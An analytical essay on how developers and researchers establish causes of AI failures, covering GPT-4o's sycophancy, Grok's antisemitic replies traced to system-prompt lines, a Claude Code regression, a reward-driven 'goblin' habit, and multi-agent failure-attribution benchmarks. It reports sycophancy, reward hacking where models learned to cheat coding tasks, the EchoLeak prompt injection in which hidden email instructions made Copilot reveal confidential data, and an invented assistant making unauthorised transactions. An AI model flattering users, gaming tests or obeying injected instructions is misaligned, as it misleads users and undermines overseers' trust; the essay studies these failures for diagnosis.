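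OpenAI's explanation became more cautious within days. It first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".

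The suspected mechanism involves reinforcement learning. A model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. It had less evidence that the memory feature contributed, having seen it make flattery worse in some cases but not broadly.

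OpenAI also wrote that each change "had looked beneficial individually", but it had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so this is no evidence against any of them as a cause of the sycophancy. A small number of users tried the update before launch and seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of data that the update used as a reward, so flattery could have raised both the reward and the trial results. OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off.

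The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery, but it doesn't show which part, because it removed every part at once. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published rates of flattery before and after, and if the Sunday prompt change had not overlapped with the rollback. OpenAI made that prompt change to reduce the harm quickly, although it blames changes in training for the flattery. A fix that works may not reveal the cause, because an instruction can suppress behavior that came from somewhere else.

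### Two changes that do little harm alone

OpenAI's suggestion that the changes "combined" is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose an update contains two changes, A and B, and the developer measures how often each version of its chatbot gives a faulty response.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 5% | 6% |
| With A | 6% | 30% |

The full update raises the fault rate by 25 percentage points, from 5% to 30%. Removing A brings the rate down to 6%, which reverses 24 of those 25 points, or 96% of the increase. Removing B does the same. If the developer treated these figures as shares of the blame, they would add up to 192%.

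Starting from the old version gives a very different answer. Each change adds one point by itself, so together the separate effects explain only two of the 25 points. The rest comes from the combination:

30 − 6 − 6 + 5 = 23

An analyst can make the shares add up by averaging each change's effect over the two orders in which the developer could have made the changes. A adds one point if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, so its average is 12.5, and so is B's. But removing A from the released chatbot would lower the fault rate by 24 points, not 12.5. An engineer who read "50 per cent due to A" in an incident record would badly underestimate the effect of removing A.

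With the same numbers, tests of separate changes can miss a serious fault because small differences take many responses to detect. The developer would need about 8,000 responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5% and 6% at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 40 from each to tell 6% from 30%. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately and also evaluates the combined model before launch, but in April the combined evaluation had no measure for this fault.

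These rates describe a general tendency, but a person harmed by one bad answer wants to know what caused that answer. The rates do narrow down the possibilities. Suppose the full update produces 30 faulty responses in 100 conversations. If we reran those conversations without A, holding the model's random choices fixed as far as possible, six responses would be faulty. Even if all six were among the original 30, the other 24 depended on A. By the same argument, at least 24 depended on B, so at least 18 of the 30 depended on both, though we can't tell from the rates which ones did.

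Interactions can also hide a cause. If either change alone had raised the rate to 30%, and both together had raised it no further, the fault would have been overdetermined. A developer who removed only one change at a time would have seen no drop in the rate and could have concluded that neither was a cause.

### The three lines in Grok's prompt

xAI made a more precise claim than OpenAI, because it said it had found the particular words responsible. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on 8 July 2025, and xAI stopped it from replying on X that evening. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update had brought a set of outdated instructions back into use, where they stayed for 16 hours. xAI then "conducted multiple ablations and experiments to pinpoint the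 main culprits". An ablation removes one part of a system, prompt or training set and measures the effect.

Through the experiments, xAI identified three lines. One instructed Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The last instructed Grok to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the original post said. According to xAI, the lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread.

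xAI published the lines and its account of their effects, but no fault rates, no number of trials and no description of what it had removed in each one. Those details matter a good deal. If xAI removed all three lines together and the offensive replies stopped, it had carried out a small rollback, and one of the lines could be innocent. If removing any one of them was enough, the replies needed all three. And if xAI found the lines by adding each to a clean prompt, each may have been enough alone. The phrase "main culprits" fits any of these.

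Even a well-documented ablation would not have supported everything xAI claimed. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that xAI blamed a faulty system prompt rather than the language model. Removing lines from a prompt while keeping the same model can show that the replies depended on those lines, but it cannot rule out that they also depended on the model. To test that, xAI would have had to give the same prompt and threads to a different model. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR that the content did not surprise him because developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). If he is right, the replies depended on both the prompt and the model. Amazon made much the same mistake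 when it said "user error … not AI".

The prompt contained another candidate cause. Before xAI gave its explanation, NPR had linked the replies to an instruction, added the previous weekend, not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on the Tuesday of the offensive posts. The timing counts against it as a sufficient cause, since the problem became acute only after Monday night's update. But the line could still have been necessary in combination with the other three, like A and B above, and xAI didn't say in its statement whether the line was in place during the ablations.

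A specialist interviewed for Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* thought a change in training was a more likely explanation than the system prompt, particularly if the prompt did not explicitly forbid Nazi statements. xAI had access to the system and he did not, so the company's account deserves more weight on this point, and the three lines probably did matter. But the public has only xAI's description of an experiment on its own product, which nobody outside the company can check.

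Grok's behaviour after the repair is also weak evidence about the cause. xAI removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published a new prompt. On 9 July it also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, an update PolitiFact notes it had planned before the incident. Any improvement could have come from any of these changes.

The symptom later returned when Grok 4, asked for its surname, sometimes answered "MechaHitler", the name Grok had given itself on 8 July. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), xAI said that Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the web for one and found the viral joke about the earlier incident. If that is correct, the name's return was not evidence against the explanation involving the three lines. An incident database that grouped the two faults by what users saw would have listed them under the same cause.

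### Finding hypotheses to test

An ablation can only test a factor that somebody has thought of removing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a way to identify candidates, adapted from the study of human error. System factors come from how a developer built the AI, including its training data, learning methods, system prompt and surrounding software. Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice an input, understand it, choose well or carry out an action. Ezell and colleagues treat these errors as closest to the incident and as results of the system and its context, without assuming that an AI has a human-like mind.

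They use the GPT-4o update as an example of system factors whose effects were unclear even to the developer. Applying the framework to Grok would suggest hypotheses like these.

| Kind of factor | Hypothesis | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| System | The old lines encouraged offensive replies | Remove the lines singly and together |
| System | Training left the model prone to such replies | Give an earlier model the same prompt and threads |
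| Contextual | Hateful posts in a thread set the tone | Keep the prompt and substitute neutral posts |
| Cognitive | Grok treated other people's posts as a style to copy | Label the posts as material to assess, not imitate |

xAI's explanation combines the old lines with the hateful posts. It fits many of the replies, but Engadget reports that some of Grok's Nazi references came without any prompting, and hateful threads cannot easily explain those.

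The cognitive category needs the most care, because "the agent misunderstood" can simply restate the failure. Ezell and colleagues encounter this problem with EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that allowed hidden instructions in an email to make Copilot reveal confidential data. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or it may have recognised the attacker's commands as malicious and complied anyway. The public advisories are consistent with both explanations, so Ezell and colleagues want investigators to see activity logs, the model's written reasoning, and records of Microsoft's defences before and after the repair. Investigators could also test Copilot with a clear label marking the email as untrusted. If it still obeyed, a failure to distinguish the commands would become a less likely explanation.

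### An ablation with a published result

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published more about a milder fault than xAI did about Grok's. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes that affected different users at different times. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug had repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and a new line in the system prompt had limited the length of the model's answers.

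The prompt line instructed Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and seen no drop in its evaluation scores. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both models tested, and Anthropic withdrew the line.

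The earlier tests had shown only that the line did no detectable harm on the tasks they covered. For the later result, Anthropic does not report how many evaluations it ran or how much their scores vary by chance, and running enough evaluations will eventually produce a drop by chance alone. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models showed the drop. Anthropic also wrote that the line did its damage "in combination with other prompt changes", so removing it from a different prompt might have had no effect. Withdrawing it was still sensible, because shortening the prompt has almost no downside.

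Test conditions can conceal a fault. Anthropic struggled to reproduce the bug that deleted reasoning because two unrelated experiments interfered, and one of them suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. A developer that removed the faulty code under those conditions could have seen no improvement and wrongly concluded that the code was harmless.

### Following a habit back to a reward

A prompt is easy to edit and test again, but training is much harder to undo. A developer can still find evidence of a cause without retraining, as OpenAI did when it investigated an odd verbal habit in its models. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent, and later models mentioned goblins and gremlins even more. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", a personality that users could select.

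Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The correlation could have come from Nerdy's prompt, which asked for playful language, so OpenAI looked at training. It compared responses to the same task with and without the creature words. Those with the words received a higher Nerdy reward in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI examined.

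This comparison is direct evidence about what the reward favoured, but not quite evidence that it favoured mentions of goblins. Responses that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. OpenAI could have checked by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the response, but it does not report doing so.

OpenAI also needed to explain why goblins appeared without the Nerdy prompt. It tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI inferred that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training, perhaps because OpenAI had reused the model's own responses as training examples. GPT-5.5's training data did contain many mentions of goblins and gremlins. But some other reward or dataset that favoured the words in both conditions could also have produced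 the parallel rise.

Mentions of the creatures fell when OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, so many of them had depended on its prompt. But the habit did not depend entirely on the prompt, because GPT-5.5 launched without the personality and still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without it. The reward is a well-supported explanation, and probably the right one, but OpenAI did not report training a model that differed only in lacking the reward. Its fix for later training removes the reward and also filters creature words out of the data, so if a later model doesn't mention goblins, that won't show which change mattered. GPT-5.5 had started training too early for this fix, so OpenAI gave it an instruction to avoid goblins instead.

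### What different investigators can test

OpenAI could examine its own rewards, which an outsider could not do. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) organises investigations around this difference in access. In its invented example, a financial firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. The assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate the incident.

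| Access | What the investigator can examine | Result in the example | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ("white-box"): the model's provider | The model's internal parameters, training data and training process | Links the behaviour to corrupted training examples | High |
| Partial ("grey-box"): the financial firm | Prompts, logs, stored documents and tool calls | Finds that a suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour | Medium |
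| Outside ("black-box"): a regulator | Inputs, outputs and timing | Confirms a pattern of harm but cannot tell a fault in the model from one in its inputs | Low |

The firm can replay inputs through the parts of the system it controls. The regulator may have to study a substitute model, which may not behave like the real one. The provider may also have updated the model since the incident, so that the original system no longer exists. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want a verifiable record that ties each observed behaviour to the exact model version, settings and documents that produced it. They write that the most stable and often most informative evidence, such as training data, is the hardest to reach for whoever first suffers the harm. Nobody has yet tested their proposal across a body of real investigations.

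Full access helps the public only if the investigator publishes its findings. xAI could presumably have examined everything in the table's first row, but readers of its statement are in roughly the same position as the regulator.

Full access does not make every method reliable either. Training-data attribution estimates how much individual training examples influenced a model's output. One common technique calculates how the output would change if an example counted for slightly more or less in training. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that in large models such methods are often approximate, sensitive to assumptions and hard for others to reproduce. They call the results "forensic indicators rather than automatic proof of causality". Their own example seems less cautious, since it gives the provider high confidence based on such an attribution. One reason for doubt is that causes can interact,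 so the effect of removing a thousand examples together can differ greatly from the sum of the small effects estimated for each one.

### Retraining without the suspect data

The most direct way to check an attribution is to remove the suspect data or reward, train the model again in the same way, and compare the two versions. This applies the but-for test to training. Retraining removes the suspect factor from what the model learns from that point on, whereas a new instruction in the prompt may only hide what the model has already learned. Training is partly random, so the developer should ideally train each version several times. A developer that removes a lot of data should also replace it with neutral data, or the comparison will mix the effect of the suspect examples with the effect of having fewer examples.

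OpenAI reported no such experiment for the flattery or the goblins. Cost is one obstacle, although a developer can often start from the model as it stood before the suspect update instead of training from scratch. Because changes can interact, a full test would cover every combination of them, which would take eight versions for the three changes OpenAI named for GPT-4o and 1,024 for ten changes. If a reward has already filled later training sets with goblins, switching it off while keeping those sets would leave some of its influence in place. By the time anyone can propose the experiment, a rollback or a new prompt has usually stopped the harm, so the company has little commercial reason to pay for a better explanation. Even METR, in its list of what investigators need, reserved such experiments for the most thorough investigations.

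Researchers can run cheaper training experiments on other models, but the results may not carry over. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training two openly available models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. Both learned to cheat and kept cheating on unfamiliar kinds of task. Earlier experiments had found that such training also led to wider misbehaviour, but these models showed essentially none on tests of character and personality. An investigator could cite the earlier work to blame a chatbot's bad character on rewarded cheating, or cite this paper to dispute that explanation, without having tested the chatbot in question.

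## Locating the step that made a group of AI agents fail

Retraining a model to test one suspected cause is slow and expensive. Restarting a failed task from the middle, with one step changed, is usually much cheaper, and it can help developers of multi-agent systems, who often need to find which agent went wrong and at which step. In such a system, one agent might plan the work, another search the web, a third do calculations and a fourth check the result. When the group gets the answer wrong, the developer has a transcript of perhaps a hundred steps to search for the mistake. Researchers call this search failure attribution, and they have tried to automate it since 2025.

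### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its usual definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t, and let τ(i,t) be the run that results from replacing that action with a correct one. The mistake is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

This is the but-for test applied to one step. If several mistakes pass, the earliest counts as the answer.

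Suppose a group of agents is estimating the cost of a conference. At step 7, the search agent copies last year's room price. At step 11, another agent correctly multiplies that price by the number of rooms, and at step 15 the checking agent approves the total without opening the source. Correcting step 7 would have given the right answer, but so would correcting step 15, if the checker had sent the work back. Under the definition, the search agent counts as the cause because its mistake came first. Choosing the earliest mistake is a convention, and a developer might reasonably prefer to fix the checker, which could catch other agents' mistakes too.

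Zhang and colleagues add that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which is ambiguous. If the agents carry on from the corrected step, a later, unrelated mistake may still make the run fail, and then neither mistake is decisive. But if every later step is guaranteed to be right, correcting any early mistake leads to success, even if that mistake did no harm.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels. They discussed the uncertain ones until everyone agreed. The labels are therefore expert opinions about what a correction would have done, based on reading the transcripts and checking the web pages the agents had used. In a later benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators worked independently, and their agreement scored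 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of having a language model, mainly GPT-4o, find the mistake. The model read the whole transcript at once, read one step at a time until it identified a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining transcript contained the mistake. Reading everything at once was the most accurate way to identify the agent that made the mistake, at 53.5 per cent. Reading step by step was the most accurate way to identify the step, but at only 14.2 per cent.

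The methods were more reliable in aggregate than on individual failures. Across the failures of one hand-built system, all three correctly identified the agent that was most often at fault. Such methods can therefore help a team decide which agent to improve, even if they are unreliable about what went wrong in a particular run.

### Better models and maps of the transcript

By August 2026 the best results on Who&When were much higher. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reported the best step accuracy on the dataset's automatically generated systems and tied for the best on its hand-built one. The table gives accuracy when the model is not given the correct answer to the agents' task.

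| | Generated systems: agent | Generated systems: step | Hand-built system: agent | Hand-built system: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Best GPT-4o result in Zhang and colleagues | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| Best result by August 2026 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 72.4% | 29.3% |

Most of the improvement on generated systems seems to come from better models. Reading the whole transcript at once, GPT-4o found the right step 13.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 found it 46.4 per cent. Bakish and colleagues raised the latter figure to 55.2 per cent by having the model turn the transcript into a graph before looking for the error.

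In this method, one agent groups the steps into nodes and summarises what each node received and produced. It draws an arrow between two nodes when the later one reused part of the earlier one's work in a way connected with the failure. Another agent starts from a suspicious node and follows the arrows backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier node only when it can confirm from the original log that the error was inherited from there. In the conference example, it would trace the wrong total at step 11 back to the price at step 7 and stop there.

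The result is a new record, with 69 correct out of 125 transcripts against 65 out of 126 for the previous best, but a lead that small could easily be luck. The arrows are also a language model's interpretation of the text. They are useful hypotheses about a chain of influence, but an arrow from step 7 to the wrong answer does not show that the answer depended on step 7.

A fuller transcript can help locate the failing step as much as having a more capable person or model read it. Many datasets store only what each agent wrote and omit the input it received. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5 per cent, presumably relative, when *Seeing the Whole Elephant* also supplied the agents' inputs and surrounding context.

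### What a high score may be rewarding

Expert labels are slow to produce, so newer benchmarks often use deliberately inserted errors instead. The largest, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) reports that each began as a successful run and was kept only if it failed after a mistake was inserted. This is better evidence that the labeled step caused the failure than an expert's opinion is, although an agent whose behavior varies randomly will sometimes fail after a harmless change too.

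Planted errors can leave traces that have nothing to do with why the run failed. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) describes a case in the Who&When Pro runs of an agent that plays text games. The agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error in 310 of 311 transcripts, because of how the creators had resumed the run. A rule that always picks the last step with reasoning is therefore 99.7 per cent accurate, though it ignores the content of that reasoning. GPT-4.1 read the transcripts and was 58.8 per cent accurate.

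Xu and Gao then trained small language models on these labels, and the models reached almost 100 per cent accuracy. When the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while models without this training lost at most 9 points. The trained models had apparently learned to detect where the reasoning stopped, which would be useless for finding an error that occurred naturally.

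On another benchmark, a simple classifier that used the words of one step at a time tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3 per cent, but the equal overall scores came from opposite results.

| Method | Planted errors | Natural errors | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

The middle column is the relevant one for investigating a real incident, but these figures rest on only 55 natural failures, mostly from a different kind of task. Some researchers now try to guard against such shortcuts. For example, *CatchBench* (2026) accepts planted errors only if a simple detector of the planting method cannot easily find them.

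Natural failures can also lack a decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers by changing a database. After each change, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right database. A single change made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent just stopped or handed the customer to a human.

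Such omissions still get a label, usually at the end of the run, because the agent gave up there. Always naming the last step was therefore correct 67 to 96 per cent of the time on the data tested. On the failures where replay confirmed a decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance.

Naagarajan and Streif looked for the point of no return, whereas Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. These can be far apart. The conference agents could have recovered from the wrong price at any time before submitting their answer, so the point of no return was the submission, not step 7. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes the decisive step as the point where failure becomes unrecoverable, but its tests use Who&When Pro, whose labels mark where somebody inserted an error. A record that contains only "decisive step: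 7" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which definition its author used.

Counting only exact matches can also make a useful answer look worthless. *VERSE* (2026) reports a test in which researchers deleted the crucial edit from a successful run. The automated reader identified the kind of fault in 96.7 per cent of 90 cases but named the exact step in only 4.4 per cent. It was within one step in 87.8 per cent, which would be close enough for most engineers.

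### Replaying the run with one step corrected

The direct way to find out what a correction would have done is to make it and let the agents continue. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model proposes several corrections to a step, and the system keeps everything before that step and re-runs everything after it. The step counts as responsible if any of the corrections leads to success.

That rule is too generous when agents behave randomly. Suppose a group would succeed one time in ten from a given step with no correction at all. Five useless corrections would still produce at least one success with probability

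1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

so in a 20-step transcript the rule might blame about eight innocent steps. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead runs a step many times and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. It lets the agent choose its action again, which tests whether a different draw would have helped. Inserting a known correction tests whether getting the step right would have helped.

Suppose the conference developers restore the run to the moment before step 7. In 20 replays they insert the original step, with last year's price, and in 20 others they insert the correct price. The agents continue freely each time. The group fails in 18 of the 20 original replays and 6 of the 20 corrected ones. The developers need the original replays for comparison because the agents may succeed on a rerun even with the wrong price.

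The difference in failure rates is

0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60

and its standard error is

√(0.90 × 0.10/20 + 0.30 × 0.70/20) ≈ 0.12

This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36 to 84 percentage points. Newcombe's method, which is better suited to small samples, gives about 30 to 77. Both results are strong evidence that the old price made failure much more likely from that point in this task, but weak evidence about other tasks. The six remaining failures show that a correct price did not guarantee success.

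The run that started the inquiry is harder to explain because it happened only once. As with the chatbot faults, the failure rates give only a range for the chance that the failure depended on step 7. In 100 such runs, 90 would fail with the old price and 30 with the correct one, so at least 60 of the 90 failures depended on step 7. At most 70 did, because only 70 runs would succeed with the correct price. The chance that the recorded failure depended on step 7 is therefore between 67 per cent (60/90) and 78 per cent (70/90).

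These bounds treat the measured rates as exact. With only 20 replays of each version, the lower bound could be anywhere from about 34 to 83 per cent. More replays would narrow that range but would not close the gap between the bounds of 67 and 78 per cent, because nobody observes the same run both with and without its mistake. An investigator could fairly record that the old price probably made the difference in this run, but not that it was 60 per cent of the cause.

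The choice of correction also matters. If the developers had inserted the finished total instead of the correct price, the group would probably have succeeded whatever else was wrong. They could check for this kind of help by rewording step 7 but keeping the old price, which should still fail about 18 times in 20. They could also test step 15 in the same way, and both steps might pass.

### What a replay assumes

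An exact replay requires control over the agents' randomness. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes an auditing system that fixes the model's parameters, the software versions and the random seeds. The system also runs replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because processing several requests together can change the order of arithmetic operations and therefore the model's output. Few developers who rent a model through another company's service can do all this.

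For those cases Du and Chen propose a statistical rule. Audita reports a cause only if the failure rate drops by at least

δ + 2ε, where ε = √(ln(4/α) / 2n)

Here δ is the smallest drop worth reporting, α is the accepted chance of a false report and n is the number of replays of each version. With 20 replays and α = 0.05, ε is about 0.33, so even with δ set to zero the drop must be at least 66 points. The conference developers' 60-point drop would not qualify, but about 25 replays of each version would be enough if the failure rates stayed the same. The rule is stricter than the confidence interval above because it holds whatever the true failure rates are.

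The outside world is often a bigger problem for replay than randomness. A website may have changed since the original run, and a payment or email can't be taken back and sent again. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing every tool's response and replaying the agents against those responses, with real side effects blocked. But a corrected agent may do something it didn't do in the original run. If the conference's search agent now opens the current price list for the first time, the replay has no stored response to supply.

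The developers could send it to the live website, but then the result of the replay would reflect both the correction and whatever has changed online. If the uncorrected replays stop failing, the developers know that they are no longer reproducing the original situation. But they would not notice a change that affects only the corrected runs, such as an organiser adding the finished total to the current price list.

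### Dividing the blame between agents

Testing one step at a time works badly when causes interact, as with the two chatbot changes that did little harm separately. In that example, averaging a change's effect over both possible orders gave its Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation. To divide blame among agents, an analyst first replaces every agent's contribution with a harmless one, then restores the real contributions one by one and records how much each raises the chance of failure. An agent's share of the blame is its average effect over all possible orders of restoring the contributions.

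The shares always add up to the total effect, so they appeal to anyone dividing a bill. But very different causal arrangements can produce the same shares. Du and Chen use another measure, the degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the total number of events in the smallest relevant cause and any other events held fixed. The results for two harmful commands are as follows:

| Arrangement | Effect of removing one command | Shapley shares | Degrees of responsibility |
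|---|---|---|---|
| Either command was enough for the harm | None | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| The harm needed both commands | Prevents the harm | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 |

An engineer who saw only the Shapley shares would not know whether fixing one agent would help. The degrees of responsibility distinguish the two cases, but they don't add up to 1, so they aren't percentages of blame. Shapley values are also slow to compute exactly, because each extra agent doubles the number of combinations to test. With ten agents, replaying each combination 20 times would take more than 20,000 runs. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore estimates the values.

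### Two accidents with the same transcript

Replay and Shapley values both rely on an accurate record of what happened. Du and Chen use a benchmark called CulpaBench to show what can go wrong. They took patterns from 42 public records of robot accidents, mostly from US workplace safety agencies, and generated more than 1,000 incidents in a simulated facility with several robots. CulpaBench is several times the size of Who&When.

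Two incidents can produce identical transcripts even though a command that caused harm in one had no physical effect in the other. Suppose two robot arms each receive an order to move into an area where a person is working, and either arm alone would be enough to cause the harm. In one accident both arms move, and in the other a safety lock stops the second arm before it moves. If the lock leaves no message, someone reading the transcripts cannot tell the accidents apart.

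Any method that uses only the transcript must give both incidents the same answer, so it must be wrong about at least one. Choosing at random doesn't help, since it would be right only about half the time. A better language model can't overcome this limit, because the missing fact isn't in the text. This argument is purely logical, so it doesn't depend on CulpaBench's other results.

Audita gets both right because it has more evidence. Each message includes the physical effect its author intended, and the system checks the recorded state of the machines to see whether that effect occurred. Audita excludes any command with no path of real effects to the accident before it analyzes dependence. In software, too, a recorded action may have no confirmed effect. At Hugging Face, OpenAI found a program that its agents had planted but no sign that any machine had run it. An effect can also go unrecorded.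 Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a command that takes effect on an outside service just before the agent's own system crashes, so the system never stores the result.

### How far the CulpaBench results carry

Du and Chen compared Audita with several other methods on 300 examples of each of five kinds of incident. Two kinds are described above. The other three were pre-emption, an omitted command such as a missing order to halt, and a chain in which one agent faithfully passes on another's instruction. Each figure is the distance between the responsibility a method assigned and the correct answer, so zero is perfect.

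| Method | Both commands enough | Second command locked | Pre-emption | Omission | Chain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Audita without its list of duties | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.367 |
| Language model reading everything at once | 0.500 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.303 |
| Changing one step at a time | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.433 |
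| Shapley values | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.095 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.452 |
| Anomaly detector | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.900 |

Because Du and Chen designed the incidents, chose the definition of responsibility and built the method that applies it, the perfect score is good evidence only that Audita correctly computes what they meant it to compute, at least in a simulator where it can re-run everything exactly. The score shows little about whether a court or an engineer would accept the definition.

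The second row matters most for causation. Audita has a list of each agent's duties, and in its final answer it blames only agents that both broke a duty and helped cause the harm. Without that list, its average error is slightly higher than the language model's. CulpaBench is thus largely a test of blame, and methods designed to find causes lose points for ignoring duties. Du and Chen found that changing the standard of duty while keeping the causal facts fixed changed the finding of culpability in 69.8 per cent of cases.

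The pre-emption column also looks too easy. Changing one step at a time is a but-for test, and it made no errors there. It would fail on the deleted customer table, because the script would have deleted the table anyway. In CulpaBench, the pre-empted command apparently never would have caused the failure on its own. If so, the benchmark leaves out the kind of pre-emption that but-for tests handle worst.

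The language model in these comparisons was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and a current one might do better on everything except the identical transcripts. On 300 accidents that had no culprit, Qwen named one every time, even though the instructions allowed the answer "NONE", while Audita named none. It would be worth knowing whether a newer model makes the same mistake. Jarmak recommends keeping an automated proposal separate from an attribution that a person has approved, and letting cases remain unresolved.

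Du and Chen also tested Audita on groups of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. The agents' mistakes came from real model behaviour after faults were planted. Without access to the correct answers, Audita had an average error of 0.159, compared with 0.223 for Shapley values and 0.589 for the language model. With the smallest of the three models tested, however, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita. This test is better evidence than the simulated accidents, but Du and Chen again used their own definition, including its duties, to determine the correct attribution.

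Who&When is the only test here that Du and Chen did not design. Its transcripts cannot be replayed, so Audita had to work without its main advantages. It identified the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time, compared with 41.3 to 51.1 per cent for the same language model using Zhang and colleagues' three reading methods. It identified the right step 32.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25.5 to 33.7 per cent for the model using those methods. Du and Chen reasonably claim only that Audita is comparable, and they have not yet tried it on physical robots or a working commercial system.

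A team can learn a lot by testing whether its own result holds up. Kuvshinova and Jin (2026), in *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents*, built an agent that diagnoses cloud failures using a graph of services, alerts and machines. On 19 test incidents, it scored 0.95 out of 1 for finding the root cause, compared with 0.68 for an earlier version. When they removed the hints about particular kinds of fault from its instructions, the score fell to 0.70, so nearly all of the improvement had come from hints that suited the benchmark. An equivalent test of Audita would use new incidents, duties and correct answers written by outsiders who don't know how it works.

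### Keeping an agent's explanation out of the causal graph

If transcripts leave out too much, developers have to decide what else to record while a system runs. Sardianos and colleagues propose a provenance graph, which shows where each piece of information came from and where it went. Its nodes include agents, model calls, pieces of text given to a model, tool calls and stored memories. Its arrows have labels such as "read", "wrote", "invoked" and "delegated". Software outside the agents records these events as they happen.

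In the conference example, the graph would contain an arrow from the old web page to the search agent's model call, and more arrows from that call through the calculation to the final total. If the checker never opened the page, no arrow would connect the two, so the omission would be easy to notice. Most of these arrows establish only that information was available. The model may have ignored a page it read, so Sardianos and colleagues use measures such as overlapping words only to choose what to test. They accept a claim of influence only after removing the text and replaying the run.

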